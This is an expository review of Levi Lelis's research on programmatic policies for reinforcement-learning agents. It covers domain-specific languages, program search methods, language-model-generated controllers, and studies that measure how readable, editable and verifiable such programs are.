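# Levi Lelis's case for writing agents' policies as programs

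## What is a programmatic policy, and what does Lelis claim for it?

A programmatic policy is a short computer program that tells an artificial agent, such as a game player or the driver of a simulated car, which action to take in each situation. Most researchers who train agents by trial and error instead use a neural network, which stores the policy as a large table of numbers. Levi Lelis, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and his co-authors have argued that programmatic policies can be easier for people to read and edit, easier to check with mathematical tools, and better at handling situations the agent did not meet in training.

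Lelis came to the subject from heuristic search, the study of how to find good solutions when there are too many combinations for a computer to try them all. He took his doctorate at Alberta in 2013, taught at the Universidade Federal de Viçosa in Brazil, and is now a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). In its profile of him, Amii describes his goal as systems that "augment people through teaching and collaboration". In the profile's example, an algorithm works out a strategy for a game, and people then learn the game from a readable manual that describes the strategy. A network that plays well would be of little use for writing the manual if nobody could follow its strategy.

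### Policies and rewards

In a sequential decision problem, each action changes the situation in which the agent must choose its next one. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, describe such problems in the field's standard form, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. A policy is a function that takes a state and returns an action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

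R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81.

This definition leaves open what a policy consists of. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice explicit by writing Π for the class of policies being considered. If a researcher picks a network architecture, Π contains one policy for every setting of the network's weights. If the researcher picks a programming language, Π contains every program the language allows. The quantity to maximize is the same either way, so an argument for programs is an argument about which Π to search.

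### Languages and programs

The languages in question are domain-specific languages (DSLs), small programming languages made for one kind of problem. A grammar defines each of them, and Bashir and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy grammar of three rules:

```
I → if(B) then C
C → c1 | c2
B → b1 | b2
```

The capital letters are placeholders, and the vertical bar means "or". To write a program, one starts from I and keeps replacing placeholders until none remain. The first rule turns I into "if(B) then C". Replacing B with the condition b1 and C with the action c1 gives "if b1 then c1", a finished program. There are two conditions and two actions, so the language contains exactly four programs:

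- if b1 then c1
- if b1 then c2
- if b2 then c1
- if b2 then c2

Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, use a close variant that also accepts a bare command, c1 or c2, which brings the total to six programs. Neither version can test b1 and b2 together, so if the best behaviour were "do c1 only when both conditions hold", no search in either language could find a program that produces it.

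Usable languages work the same way with more rules. Karel, first built to teach programming, is a grid world with a simple robot. Its DSL has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up), a few tests such as whether the cell ahead is clear, and "if", "while" and "repeat" statements. Because a loop can contain another loop, even this small grammar allows programs of any length.

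Policies for MicroRTS need a richer vocabulary. In this small real-time strategy game, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train units. Bashir and colleagues give the following five-line policy.

| Line | Instruction | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `for unit u` | Goes through the player's units one at a time, calling the current one u |
| 2 | `u.train(Worker, Right, 5)` | If u is a building that can train workers, has it train up to five, placing them on its right |
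| 3 | `if u.canHarvest()` | Checks whether u is able to collect resources, which only workers are |
| 4 | `u.harvest(2)` | If so, sends u to collect, with two workers on the job |
| 5 | `u.build(Barracks, EnemyDir, 8)` | Has u put up barracks, as many as eight, on the side facing the enemy |

The computer runs the whole program at every time step of the game. Someone who doesn't know MicroRTS can still see the plan, which is to train a few workers, keep two of them gathering resources, and use those resources to build barracks near the front. They can also see that no line trains a soldier or orders an attack.

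By contrast, the robot starts a Karel program only once, and that run determines every action until the end. One short example reads, in effect, "if there is a marker here, pick it up and then move". After picking up the marker, the robot moves without checking its surroundings again, because "move" is the next instruction. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, therefore treat a Karel program as a policy whose internal state is the current position in the program. That position and the robot's latest observation together determine the next action.

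A neural network, by contrast, is specified by numbers. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) works through a tiny one with two inputs, three intermediate units and one output, which thirteen numbers specify completely. The first unit multiplies the inputs by −2.7 and −0.8, subtracts 0.4, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. For the inputs 0.5 and −0.5, two of the three units pass on zero, and the network returns 3.5. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but none of the thirteen numbers corresponds to anything like "harvest" or "barracks", and the networks that play games have far more of them.

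Bashir and colleagues point out that a neural network is also a program, written in a language whose instructions add layers and units. They conclude that calling a policy a program "does not guarantee interpretability". Any advantage of programmatic policies must therefore come from the particular language they are written in.

### Four claims and the reasons for them

Lelis and his co-authors base their whole case on the idea that a well-chosen DSL limits the policy to forms that a person or a proof tool can handle and builds in assumptions that suit the problem. They claim four benefits from this, and some could hold even if others do not.

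The advantage they mention most is readability. The instructions in a DSL can name things people in the field already talk about, and a program can leave out whatever it does not need. For example, in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their agent had 29 sensors, but the program they found for acceleration reads only two. It sets a target engine-speed reading of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. How readable a program is also depends on the reader. Anyone can follow the rule for engine speed, but the rest of this program is a standard formula from control engineering, with coefficients such as 48.79, and would mean little to a reader without that training.

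The second claim is that people can edit the programs. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023), including Lelis, write in *Choosing Well Your Opponents* that experts can "interpret and modify" the game-playing programs a computer produces, and they suggest this would be valuable in the games industry. For example, a designer who wants the MicroRTS player above to gather resources faster can change the 2 in line 4 to a 4. A neural network has no obvious place to make that change, so the designer would probably have to alter the reward and train the network again. Writing such programs is also familiar work, since human programmers wrote the winning entries in the two MicroRTS competitions before that paper. But the edited program may play worse. The 2 was tested together with all the other lines during the search, so a person who changes one line has to test the program again.

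Verification means proving that a policy has some property in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows why a policy's form matters for verification, using decision trees, which are nested if-then tests ending in actions. In a toy version of the video game Pong, five numbers describe the ball and the paddle. The tree divides the possible states into regions, and within each region a linear equation gives the next state. The statement "the ball never gets past the paddle" then becomes a finite collection of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and standard software can search for a starting state that violates it. If the software proves that none exists, the policy is safe from every starting state under the game's rules of motion.

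Many neural networks also break down into linear pieces, so the obstacle is mostly their size. Orfanos and Lelis's method turns a network with n units into a tree n levels deep, which can have up to 2ⁿ branches. Bastani and colleagues kept their trees under 1,000 nodes.

A tree of several hundred nodes is small for a solver but too large for a person to follow, so a policy can be verifiable without being readable. This is in slight tension with Bashir and colleagues, who list formal verification among the advantages of interpretability, because proof software needs a manageable structure but not familiar words.

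Lelis's last claim is that programs generalize better, meaning that they keep working on problems that differ systematically from those in training. Lelis attributes this to inductive bias, the set of assumptions a learner starts with before it sees any data. The Karel language, for example, supplies such a bias through its tests, which cover only the robot's own cell and the cells around it, so no program can look up the robot's coordinates or the size of the grid. This favours rules that work on a grid of any size, such as "follow the right-hand wall", which is easy to express in Karel and gets a robot out of a large maze as well as a small one. It does not guarantee such rules, since a program that repeats "move" seven times crosses an 8×8 grid but falls short on a larger one. The advantage may also come from the restricted view rather than from the program. A researcher can give a network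 the same few observations, and Rajabpour and colleagues, including Lelis, have since trained networks in that way to question the claim.

### Where the claims come from and how Lelis words them

Verma and colleagues made most of the case for programmatic policies in 2018, before Lelis's work on it. They argued that policies could be written in a readable language, that the language's built-in bias would help them generalize, that there would be a smaller space to search, and that existing tools could verify the programs. Bastani and colleagues also argued for verification that year, and papers from Lelis's group regularly credit both. Verma and colleagues did not list editing by hand as a benefit, but it fits Lelis's interest in games and teaching, where a person is meant to take over what the machine has found.

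How strongly Lelis puts the case depends on where and when he is speaking. *Levi H. S. Lelis*, the older of two profiles by CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that has funded his chair since 2020, calls the synthesis of programs "arguably one of the most promising research directions" for dealing with systems that people cannot interpret. It adds that people might learn from the programs. *AI in Video Games*, a talk for a general audience that Amii published in September 2021, also emphasized what people can learn from machines. According to Amii's description, Lelis discussed how to bring out the insights in deep neural networks and other "black box" systems, and how to extract strategies from them. Neither the profile nor the talk mentions proof or generalization.

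The technical papers make more cautious claims. In 2022 Medeiros and colleagues wrote that people can "often" understand, verify and even modify such programs, but acknowledged that good ones are hard to find. Orfanos and Lelis open their 2023 paper by saying that programmatic policies are "more amenable to verification" than neural ones and "tend to be easier to understand". They cite Bastani and colleagues for both points, although the stated goal of that work was only verification.

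Lelis states the claim most carefully in the abstract of *Programmatic policies*, an undated seminar at MIT hosted by Armando Solar-Lezama, who co-wrote the 2018 verification paper. "Depending on the domain-specific language used," he writes, programs "may offer advantages over other representations", especially in generalization and interpretability. Read strictly, the condition replaces any claim about programs in general with a separate claim to test for each language. He also describes the LINT score, which uses language models to measure interpretability. This suggests that by then he regarded readability as something to measure.

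By November 2024, Lelis had turned his attention to reuse. In *Learning Libraries of Programmatic Policies*, a talk at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles, Lelis (2024) argued that agents should keep a library of working pieces, as programmers do. An agent facing a stream of tasks would store the behaviours it learns and combine them to solve later tasks faster. This benefit does not require a human reader, and it does not strictly require programs either, since some of the reusable behaviours in the talk came from cutting neural networks into smaller ones.

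The generalization claim has changed the most. In June 2025 Rajabpour and colleagues argued that the usual benchmarks do not show the advantage earlier researchers had reported for programs. A 2026 successor, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, attributes much of the reported gap to differences in how researchers trained the two kinds of policy. The 2025 paper does not dispute the other benefits, though on readability it offers only an intuition that the programs examined "tend to be more interpretable" than the networks.

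None of this seems to have reduced his interest in programs. According to the newer of the two profiles, a French one from CIFAR that lists papers from 2024, he thinks representing an agent's knowledge as programs is the most promising route to agents that learn continually, efficiently and safely. The profile does not explain what "safely" covers. The main obstacle, it says, is that the spaces of programs are very large and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their weights, does not work in them.

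## How are the programs found, and what does the choice of language cost?

Gradient descent can train a neural network because the weights are numbers, and a small change to a weight usually changes the network's behavior only slightly. Program instructions can't be adjusted gradually in this way, since there is no instruction halfway between "move" and "turn left". Anyone who wants a programmatic policy must either search for it some other way or pick a language simple enough for gradient descent to work, and both options have drawbacks.

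### Why the search is hard

Karel's language has five actions, so there are 5ⁿ different sequences of n actions. That makes about 9.8 million sequences of length ten and about 95 trillion of length twenty, before counting any tests or loops. There are too many programs to run them all, so the usual alternative is local search, which starts from a random program, makes small random edits to produce a set of "neighbours", runs them and moves to the best one.

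Local search works well when similar programs earn similar rewards, but often they don't. The Karel program "while the front is clear, move" moves the robot forward until it reaches a wall. Replacing "move" with "turn left" makes a robot in the middle of an empty grid spin on the spot until time runs out. Verma and colleagues cite this irregularity as their reason for not guiding the search by reward alone.

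Other edits don't change how the program behaves. Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, give the example of inserting "if False then c1", where c1 never runs. They observed that much of the search in MicroRTS goes to evaluating programs that are written differently but play identically. When all of a program's neighbours behave the same way, they get the same score, and the search has to start again even if a good program is only a few edits away.

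### Copying a neural network

In 2018 Verma and colleagues got around this by first training a neural network, called a neural oracle, and then searching for a program that acts like it. They used their algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), in the racing simulator TORCS.

1. A person writes a sketch, a restricted grammar that fixes the rough shape of the program. For driving, the sketch allowed if-then-else rules that switch between standard engineering controllers, and left the conditions and the numbers open.
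2. The trained network drives one lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's action at each step.
3. The algorithm lists templates (programs with blanks for the numbers), shortest first, and fills in the blanks so that each program's actions come close to the network's. It drives with several of the closest imitators and starts from the one with the highest reward.
4. The current program drives a lap. It may get into situations the network never met, such as steering towards a wall, so the algorithm looks up what the network would do there and adds this to the record.
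5. The algorithm tries templates similar to the current program, keeps the one that differs least from the network over the whole record, and goes back to step 4. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

Copying the network is an easier goal than maximizing reward because every recorded situation gives a direct comparison, while the reward for a lap combines the effects of many decisions. On the easier of two tracks, the finished program took 1:01.56 per lap and the network took 54.27 seconds. On the harder track, the times were 2:38.87 and 1:49.66. Without an oracle, the search found a program that took over two minutes on the easier track, but in the twelve hours allowed it found none that could finish the harder one. Removing either the sketch or step 4 was worse, since no program then completed a lap on either track. The method therefore depended at least as much on a person who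 already knew what a driving program should look like as on the oracle.

Lelis raises a more basic objection in the abstract of his MIT seminar. The oracle may do things that no program in the DSL can do. Because of this representation gap, the closest copy need not be the best program. Suppose the network brakes very late before a bend because it can then steer sharply. A program that cannot steer so sharply should brake early, but a search that scores programs on how closely they imitate the network will favour braking late. Lelis concludes that the approach probably works best when the "program" is itself a neural network, which is not the kind of program the search is meant to find.

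Some recent measurements fit his objection. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) trained networks on standard control tasks and copied them into decision trees with VIPER, the method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's 2018 verification paper. On a pole-balancing task, the tree matched the network's perfect score of 500. On a lunar-landing task, the network averaged 283 and the tree 164. Some of the drop could come from imperfect copying rather than the limits of the tree, and the averages cover only three runs.

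Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. PROPEL, a 2019 successor to NDPS, trains the network so that it stays close to what the language can express, as Rajabpour and colleagues explain. Lelis prefers to take only the outline of a program from imitation. Medeiros and colleagues tried this in MicroRTS and in the dice game Can't Stop. Their first search looks for programs that reproduce a player's recorded moves and tests the better imitators in actual games. A second search starts from the imitator that played best and scores programs only on how they do against the opponent, so it can replace any part of that first program.

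The player in the records doesn't have to be strong or to be a network. Copying a Can't Stop player that moved at random still helped, because even its moves show that a player must keep deciding whether to stop or roll again. In MicroRTS, one version of the method produced a program that beat COAC on large maps. COAC had won the most recent competition at the time, and none of the searches without a sketch produced a program that beat it on those maps.

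### A map of programs, or the programs themselves?

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used no oracle. They objected that the templates in earlier work limited the programs and that someone had to design new ones for every task. Their system, LEAPS, begins with 50,000 randomly generated Karel programs unrelated to any particular task. It uses most of them to train an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a program. The training also pushes programs that behave alike toward similar numbers, even when their text differs, as with "move, move" and "repeat twice: move". This produces a latent space, in which each point stands for a program.

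To solve a task, LEAPS picks points on the map, decodes them into programs and runs them, then picks new points nearer the average of the best ones. A successor, HPRL, can also build programs unlike those used to make the map.

In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis asked whether building the latent space was worthwhile. They pointed out that, like the space of programs, it has many dimensions and offers no gradient, because scoring a point requires decoding it and running the program. They compared it with hill climbing, one of the simplest forms of local search. Hill climbing draws a random program from the grammar and makes 250 neighbours, each by replacing a random piece of the program with a newly generated one. It scores every program by its average reward over 16 starting positions and moves to a neighbour that scores better. If none does, it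 restarts from a new random program. The search ends after a million evaluations.

They ran this on ten Karel tasks, each with a top score of 1. Six were the tasks from the LEAPS paper, such as finding the way through a maze or putting a marker in each corner of the grid. Hill climbing and HPRL solved all six, while LEAPS solved two and scored as low as 0.32 on another. The other four tasks were harder.

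| Task | What the robot has to do | LEAPS | HPRL | Hill climbing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | Pick up a marker to open a door, then reach a goal behind it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | Visit every cell without crossing its own path | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | Put one marker in every empty cell | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Snake | Collect markers while its body grows behind it | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

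The scores on DoorKey suggest why. Picking up the marker earns 0.5, and reaching the goal earns the other 0.5. LEAPS and HPRL both scored exactly 0.50, so they seem to have found programs that pick up the marker and then got stuck at a local maximum, where no nearby program scores higher. To test this explanation, Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing from 10,000 random starts in each space and counted how often it reached a given score. It was never less likely to reach that score in the original program space than in the latent space, and was often much more likely. The latent space does contain programs that score above 0.5 on DoorKey, but the search never found them. Even in the program space, only a tiny fraction of the starts scored that high, so hill climbing needs enough compute to restart many times.

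The map did not cause every low score. The same researchers tried a search that keeps several good points on the map instead of averaging them, and it scored 1.00 on Seeder, where LEAPS had scored 0.51. On DoorKey, it still scored only 0.50, like the others.

The strongest evidence against latent spaces seems to be that neighbouring programs in the original space, which needs no training, already behaved about as similarly as neighbouring points in the latent space. Still, this evidence comes from one grid world and programs of at most 45 symbols, and the random programs were generated using hand-set probabilities that make "move" as likely as the other four actions combined. A learned latent space might be more useful for longer programs if it reduced the number of candidates enough.

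### Languages that gradient descent can handle

For one family of languages, Orfanos and Lelis showed that a network can be converted directly into a program, with no search among programs. The programs are oblique decision trees, in which each test uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The networks are ReLU networks like the thirteen-number one described earlier, in which each unit passes on zero if its total is negative. Once we know which units pass on zero, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test the units one at a time and put the right sum at the end of each branch, which gives the same output as the network for every input.

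For the thirteen-number network and the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the tree makes three tests:

| Test | Left-hand side | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4 ≤ 0 | −1.35 | True, so unit 1 passes on zero |
| 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6 ≤ 0 | −0.30 | True, so unit 2 passes on zero |
| 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 ≤ 0 | 1.75 | False, so unit 3 passes on 1.75 |

The network multiplies the third unit's value by 1.2 and adds 1.4, which gives 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5. The tree has the same calculation at the end of this branch, written in terms of the inputs:

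1.2(x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4 = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84

With these inputs, that is 0.6 + 0.06 + 2.84, which is also 3.5. An input that switches on a different set of units reaches a different branch with its own formula.

One can get a programmatic policy by training a small network in the ordinary way and translating it. Orfanos and Lelis use actor-critic training, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates future rewards. Only the first has to be small, because the second isn't translated. They compared trees of depth six on eight simulated control tasks. Their method had a higher average reward than NDPS on seven of them, including Hopper, a one-legged robot, where it averaged 3,715 against 1,646. It also did better on five of the eight than π-PRL, which applies gradient descent to a softened version of a tree. But π-PRL was well ahead on HalfCheetah, a running robot, with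 10,773 against 7,741.

Translation is better suited to longer programs. In π-PRL, the computation needed for training grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, whereas for a network it grows only in proportion to the number of units. With 32 units, Orfanos and Lelis scored 11,428 on HalfCheetah, although their score on a swimming task fell from 366 to 271. A full tree of depth 32 has over four billion branches. The HalfCheetah policy used only about 2,000 of them in 100 episodes, so most can be removed, but 2,000 branches are still a lot to read.

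They acknowledge two limits. The trees have no loops, so they cannot contain an instruction like "while not facing a wall, move to the right". The user also has to supply the program's structure by deciding how many units the network has and how to arrange them.

π-PRL finds the structure for itself, but it runs into trouble at the end of training. Until then it does not commit to a single program. It replaces each hard "if" with a weighted blend of the two branches and gives a probability to each of many possible program structures, since gradient descent can adjust weights and probabilities. To get an actual program it must then keep the most probable structure and throw away the rest, including branches that the blended policy relied on. Hu and colleagues measured the damage. In a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward fell from 363 to −506, and further training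 only brought it back to −224. In a hurdles task for HalfCheetah it went from 250 to −849 and then to −444.

Their own method, DiPRL, adds a penalty during training for spreading probability over many structures. It measures the spread by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each structure. H is 0 when one structure has all the probability and about 1.39 when four share it equally. Hu and colleagues prove that the discarded share of probability is at most 1 − e^(−H), so if training brings H down to 0.05, less than 5% is discarded. DiPRL's final programs scored 220 in the maze and 724 over the hurdles. These are averages of three runs, and the scores of the blended policies varied widely between runs. In the maze the blend still did better than DiPRL's single program, so committing to one program reduced performance there even with the penalty. DiPRL's language also has no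 loops.

Choosing a language therefore involves a trade-off. If the language has only if-then-else rules and weighted sums, gradient descent can find the programs, but every small ReLU network is already a program in that language. The reverse is almost true, except that a tree's output can jump abruptly where a ReLU network's can only change steeply. Programs in this language seem unlikely to behave much better than networks of the same size with the same inputs. In a language with loops and instructions like "harvest", one line can express what a network would have to learn from scratch, but the search is discrete, and an expert has to work out in advance which instructions the task needs.

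### Getting language models to write the programs

Moraes and Lelis showed in 2024 that search in MicroRTS is faster with a library of program pieces that all behave differently, because inserting one of them is more likely to change what the program does than inserting random code. But the agent had to build the library on an earlier map. Large language models are trained on a great deal of code and contain general knowledge of how to win a strategy game, so *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) gets the pieces from a language model before the agent has played at all.

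Their system gives the model a description of the task and the grammar of the DSL, and asks for 120 programs for MicroRTS or 100 for Karel. It breaks each program into all its parts and keeps one part for each distinct behaviour. It then searches for a good program by hill climbing, considering 1,000 neighbours of the current program at a time. About 60% of the neighbours are made by inserting one of these parts. The rest are made by random edits, which keep every program in the language reachable.

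The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and even the best complete program they wrote did poorly on every task. But their programs were useful when cut into pieces. A search that used the pieces often needed far fewer games than plain hill climbing, apparently because some of them already did jobs like collecting resources and training units. Adding more pieces helped up to about 5,000 and made no difference after that. Both models date from 2024, so the finding that a model cannot write a good policy on its own may well be out of date.

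InnateCoder's programs also played the winners of three MicroRTS competitions. COAC and Mayari are human-written programs, and RAISocketAI is a neural network that had a larger training budget than InnateCoder. The figures below are winning rates over four maps, with a draw counting as half a win, so 50 means an even match.

| Source of the pieces | COAC | RAISocketAI | Mayari | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
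| GPT-4o | 53.75 | 36.25 | 71.25 | 53.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.79 | 70.00 | 58.17 | 57.32 |
| Both | 70.14 | 72.92 | 46.39 | 63.15 |

InnateCoder did better on average, but its results against individual opponents are erratic. Adding Llama's pieces to GPT-4o's doubled the winning rate against RAISocketAI but cut it from 71 to 46 against Mayari. Moraes and colleagues attribute this to training, where programs face only opponents written in the same DSL. The competition winners can do things that the DSL does not allow. Each figure is also based on only nine programs, so I would not read much into the smaller differences.

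InnateCoder still needs someone to design its DSL, but other researchers let the language model write ordinary Python instead. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) argue that DSLs need careful design and limit what a policy can express. They found that a model is good at structuring a controller but chooses poor numerical values for it. Their system therefore replaces every number in the model's code with a placeholder and has a separate optimizer tune the values in simulation. With a small 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the reward from 159 to 252 on a running task and from 34 to 153 on a simulated four-legged robot.

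Hot steel rolling, in which a mill flattens a heated slab over several passes, is closer to industrial use. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, in nearly all runs Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Python controllers for a simulated mill and revise them after seeing how they performed. The best controller scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple handwritten one, but it also broke force and torque limits more often (13 times against 4 in 81 test cases). Only one of the 52 runs found it. The median run's best controller scored 30.4, worse than the handwritten one. Repeating the search therefore seems necessary, and it is practical, since a run of 30 rounds took about 40 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens.

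Nobody had to design a language for the steel mill, but the prompt still required expert work. It contained the full source code of the simulated environment and its reward function, along with notes on the metallurgy of that grade of steel. Python also lacks the restrictions that Lelis and his co-authors base their case on, so a Python controller can be as long and tangled as the model makes it.

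## Can people read, edit and verify the programs?

For years, researchers supported the claim that programmatic policies are readable by printing one and explaining it. Bashir and colleagues call this evidence "anecdotal", and their examples include a 2023 paper that Lelis co-wrote. *LINT*, Bashir's 2024 master's thesis, which Lelis supervised, reprints another example, the acceleration program for TORCS, which its creators considered interpretable without any systematic test. Orfanos and Lelis admitted that they had assumed people could read their decision trees and had not checked.

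### The LINT score

Because studies with human readers are slow and expensive, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) proposed a cheaper measure, the LINT score, in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. They assumed that if a program is readable, one reader can describe in plain words what it does, and another who sees only the description can write a program that behaves the same way. They used language models as both readers.

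1. The first model, the explainer, receives the program and a description of its DSL. It describes the agent's behaviour without programming terms or line-by-line instructions.
2. A second model, the verifier, checks that the description follows those rules. If it doesn't, the explainer tries again.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, receives the description and the DSL but not the original program, and writes a new program.
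4. A computer compares how the two programs behave, for instance by counting how often they choose the same action. A score of 1 means they always agree.

Without the rules in step 1, the explainer could list the weights of a small neural network and the reconstructor could copy them. The network would then get a perfect score even though nobody could understand it.

One of the Karel programs that Bashir and colleagues tested searches a maze for a marker. If the way to the right is clear, the robot turns right. Otherwise it turns left until the way ahead is clear. Then it moves, and it repeats these steps until it finds the marker. GPT-4 described the program correctly, and another copy of GPT-4 turned the description into a program with different lines but identical behaviour. Other attempts went wrong, so the maze program's average score was only 0.63.

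To test the score, the researchers added useless code to programs, a standard way of making software hard to understand. One program stops as soon as the robot finds a marker, and they inserted instructions for when it finds one. For MicroRTS, the average agreement between original and reconstruction fell from 0.721 to 0.646 with a little useless code and to 0.578 with more. For Karel, it fell from 0.327 to 0.182 and then 0.088.

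The Karel average was low even before they added anything, because three of the five programs scored below 0.05. The other two scored 0.93 and 0.63. So either most of these programs were not readable, or GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a human reader.

### What human readers understood

Bashir and colleagues recruited students and others through the mailing lists of two computing science departments in different countries. Sixty people looked at MicroRTS programs and 33 at Karel programs. They first read a tutorial on the game and its language and answered review questions. They then rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5 and picked which of several videos of an agent best matched the program.

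These are the average results for Karel:

| Program | Lines | LINT score | Rating out of 5 | Picked the right video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StairClimber | 5 | 0.93 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 7 | 0.63 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 12 | 0.01 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 12 | 0.02 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | 14 | 0.05 | 3.09 | 31% |

The StairClimber program repeats "turn left, move, turn right, move" until the robot finds a marker, which takes it up a staircase one step at a time. Most people understood it, but the 31% for TopOff is about what one would expect if nobody had understood the program and everyone had guessed. Guessing would be right 33% of the time if each question offered three videos and 25% of the time if it offered four, though Bashir and colleagues do not report the number.

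In TopOff, the robot must add a second marker wherever there is already one in the bottom row of the grid. The program does this as it walks the robot along the row, but it also contains two inner loops that never run. One would run while the cell to the robot's right is clear and the other while the cell to its left is blocked, but a robot walking along the bottom row from the left-hand corner always has the wall on its right and open grid on its left. Deleting nine of the program's fourteen lines would not change what the robot does. The search had left in the same kind of useless code that the researchers added by hand in their other test, and removing it automatically might make such programs much easier to read.

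Answers to the two questions did not always match. Seeder had the lowest rating, yet 66% of people picked the right video for it. Some participants said they could easily rule out a few of the options, so a correct answer doesn't prove that someone understood the program.

For MicroRTS, the study used two programs and a cluttered version of each. Both originals had an average rating of 3.90, and 56% and 59% of people picked the right video. The cluttered versions averaged 3.40 and 3.19, and 49% and 40% of people picked the right video. The drop in ratings was statistically significant, but the drop in correct answers was not.

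LINT tracked these results only loosely. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.447 for Karel and 0.278 for MicroRTS, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with correct video answers was 0.204 and 0.126. LINT still did better than GPT-4 rating the programs directly, which had correlations of 0.02 and −0.16 with people's ratings. Bashir and colleagues conclude that LINT can tell programs apart when they differ a lot in readability, but not when they are close. They tested only nine programs, two of which are cluttered copies of two others.

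The score also depends on the language model used. A model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, or less knowledge of some formula than an engineer. A model newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would probably reconstruct more of the programs, raising their scores without making them easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues warn against training a system to maximize LINT, because the explainer might then produce descriptions that only another language model could use.

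The biggest gap is that neither study included a neural policy, so the results show that some programs are easier to follow than others, but not how much easier any of them is than a network. The studies also left out oblique decision trees, and Lelis's own papers differ on whether people can read them. Orfanos and Lelis assumed that such trees are inherently interpretable. Bashir and colleagues expect that ordinary programmers would find them unreadable, because each test combines many inputs and the tests are chained together, but that experts might manage small trees with mostly zero weights.

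### Measuring readability by time and size

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared programs with networks in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, but did not use human readers. They made about 40,000 simple policies (decision trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small networks) by copying expert networks. They then rewrote policies as plain Python with every calculation spelled out, and measured how long the code took to choose an action and its size in bytes. They used time as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

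Decision trees were quicker than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree. However, a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. For example, a network did best on a lunar-landing task and a tree on Pong.

These measures leave out one of the main reasons for using a DSL, which is that its instructions mean something to people. Renaming "harvest" to "h" would make a program smaller, so it would score as more readable. Kohler and colleagues also say their method needs more work before it can handle loops whose length depends on the situation, as in many Karel programs. Their results are therefore more relevant to trees than to the programs Bashir and colleagues tested.

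They do cite earlier user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than oblique trees or networks. Those studies support the idea that a model's form affects how easily people understand it, but they give little support for oblique trees in particular.

### Editing

The evidence on editing is thinner than the evidence on reading, since neither of the LINT user studies asked anyone to change a program.

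Orfanos and Lelis give one small example from the mountain-car task, in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. It can't get there by accelerating to the right the whole time, so it must first build up energy by rolling back to the left. Their method produced a program with a single test, based on a weighted sum of the car's position and velocity, and a formula for each outcome. They noticed that velocity outweighed everything else and cut the program down by hand to one rule that accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving. The average reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2, and anything above 90 counts as solving the task.

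This worked because one term happened to dominate. Another program in the same paper, which balances a pendulum, also contains a single test, 7.78 − 15.7x − 21.7y − 8.48ω ≤ 0, where x and y give the pendulum's angle and ω is its speed of rotation. One branch uses nine fixed coefficients, and in the other some of the coefficients depend on the pendulum's position and speed. The program is very short, but there is no obvious way to describe it in a sentence or to know which number to change if the pendulum swings too far.

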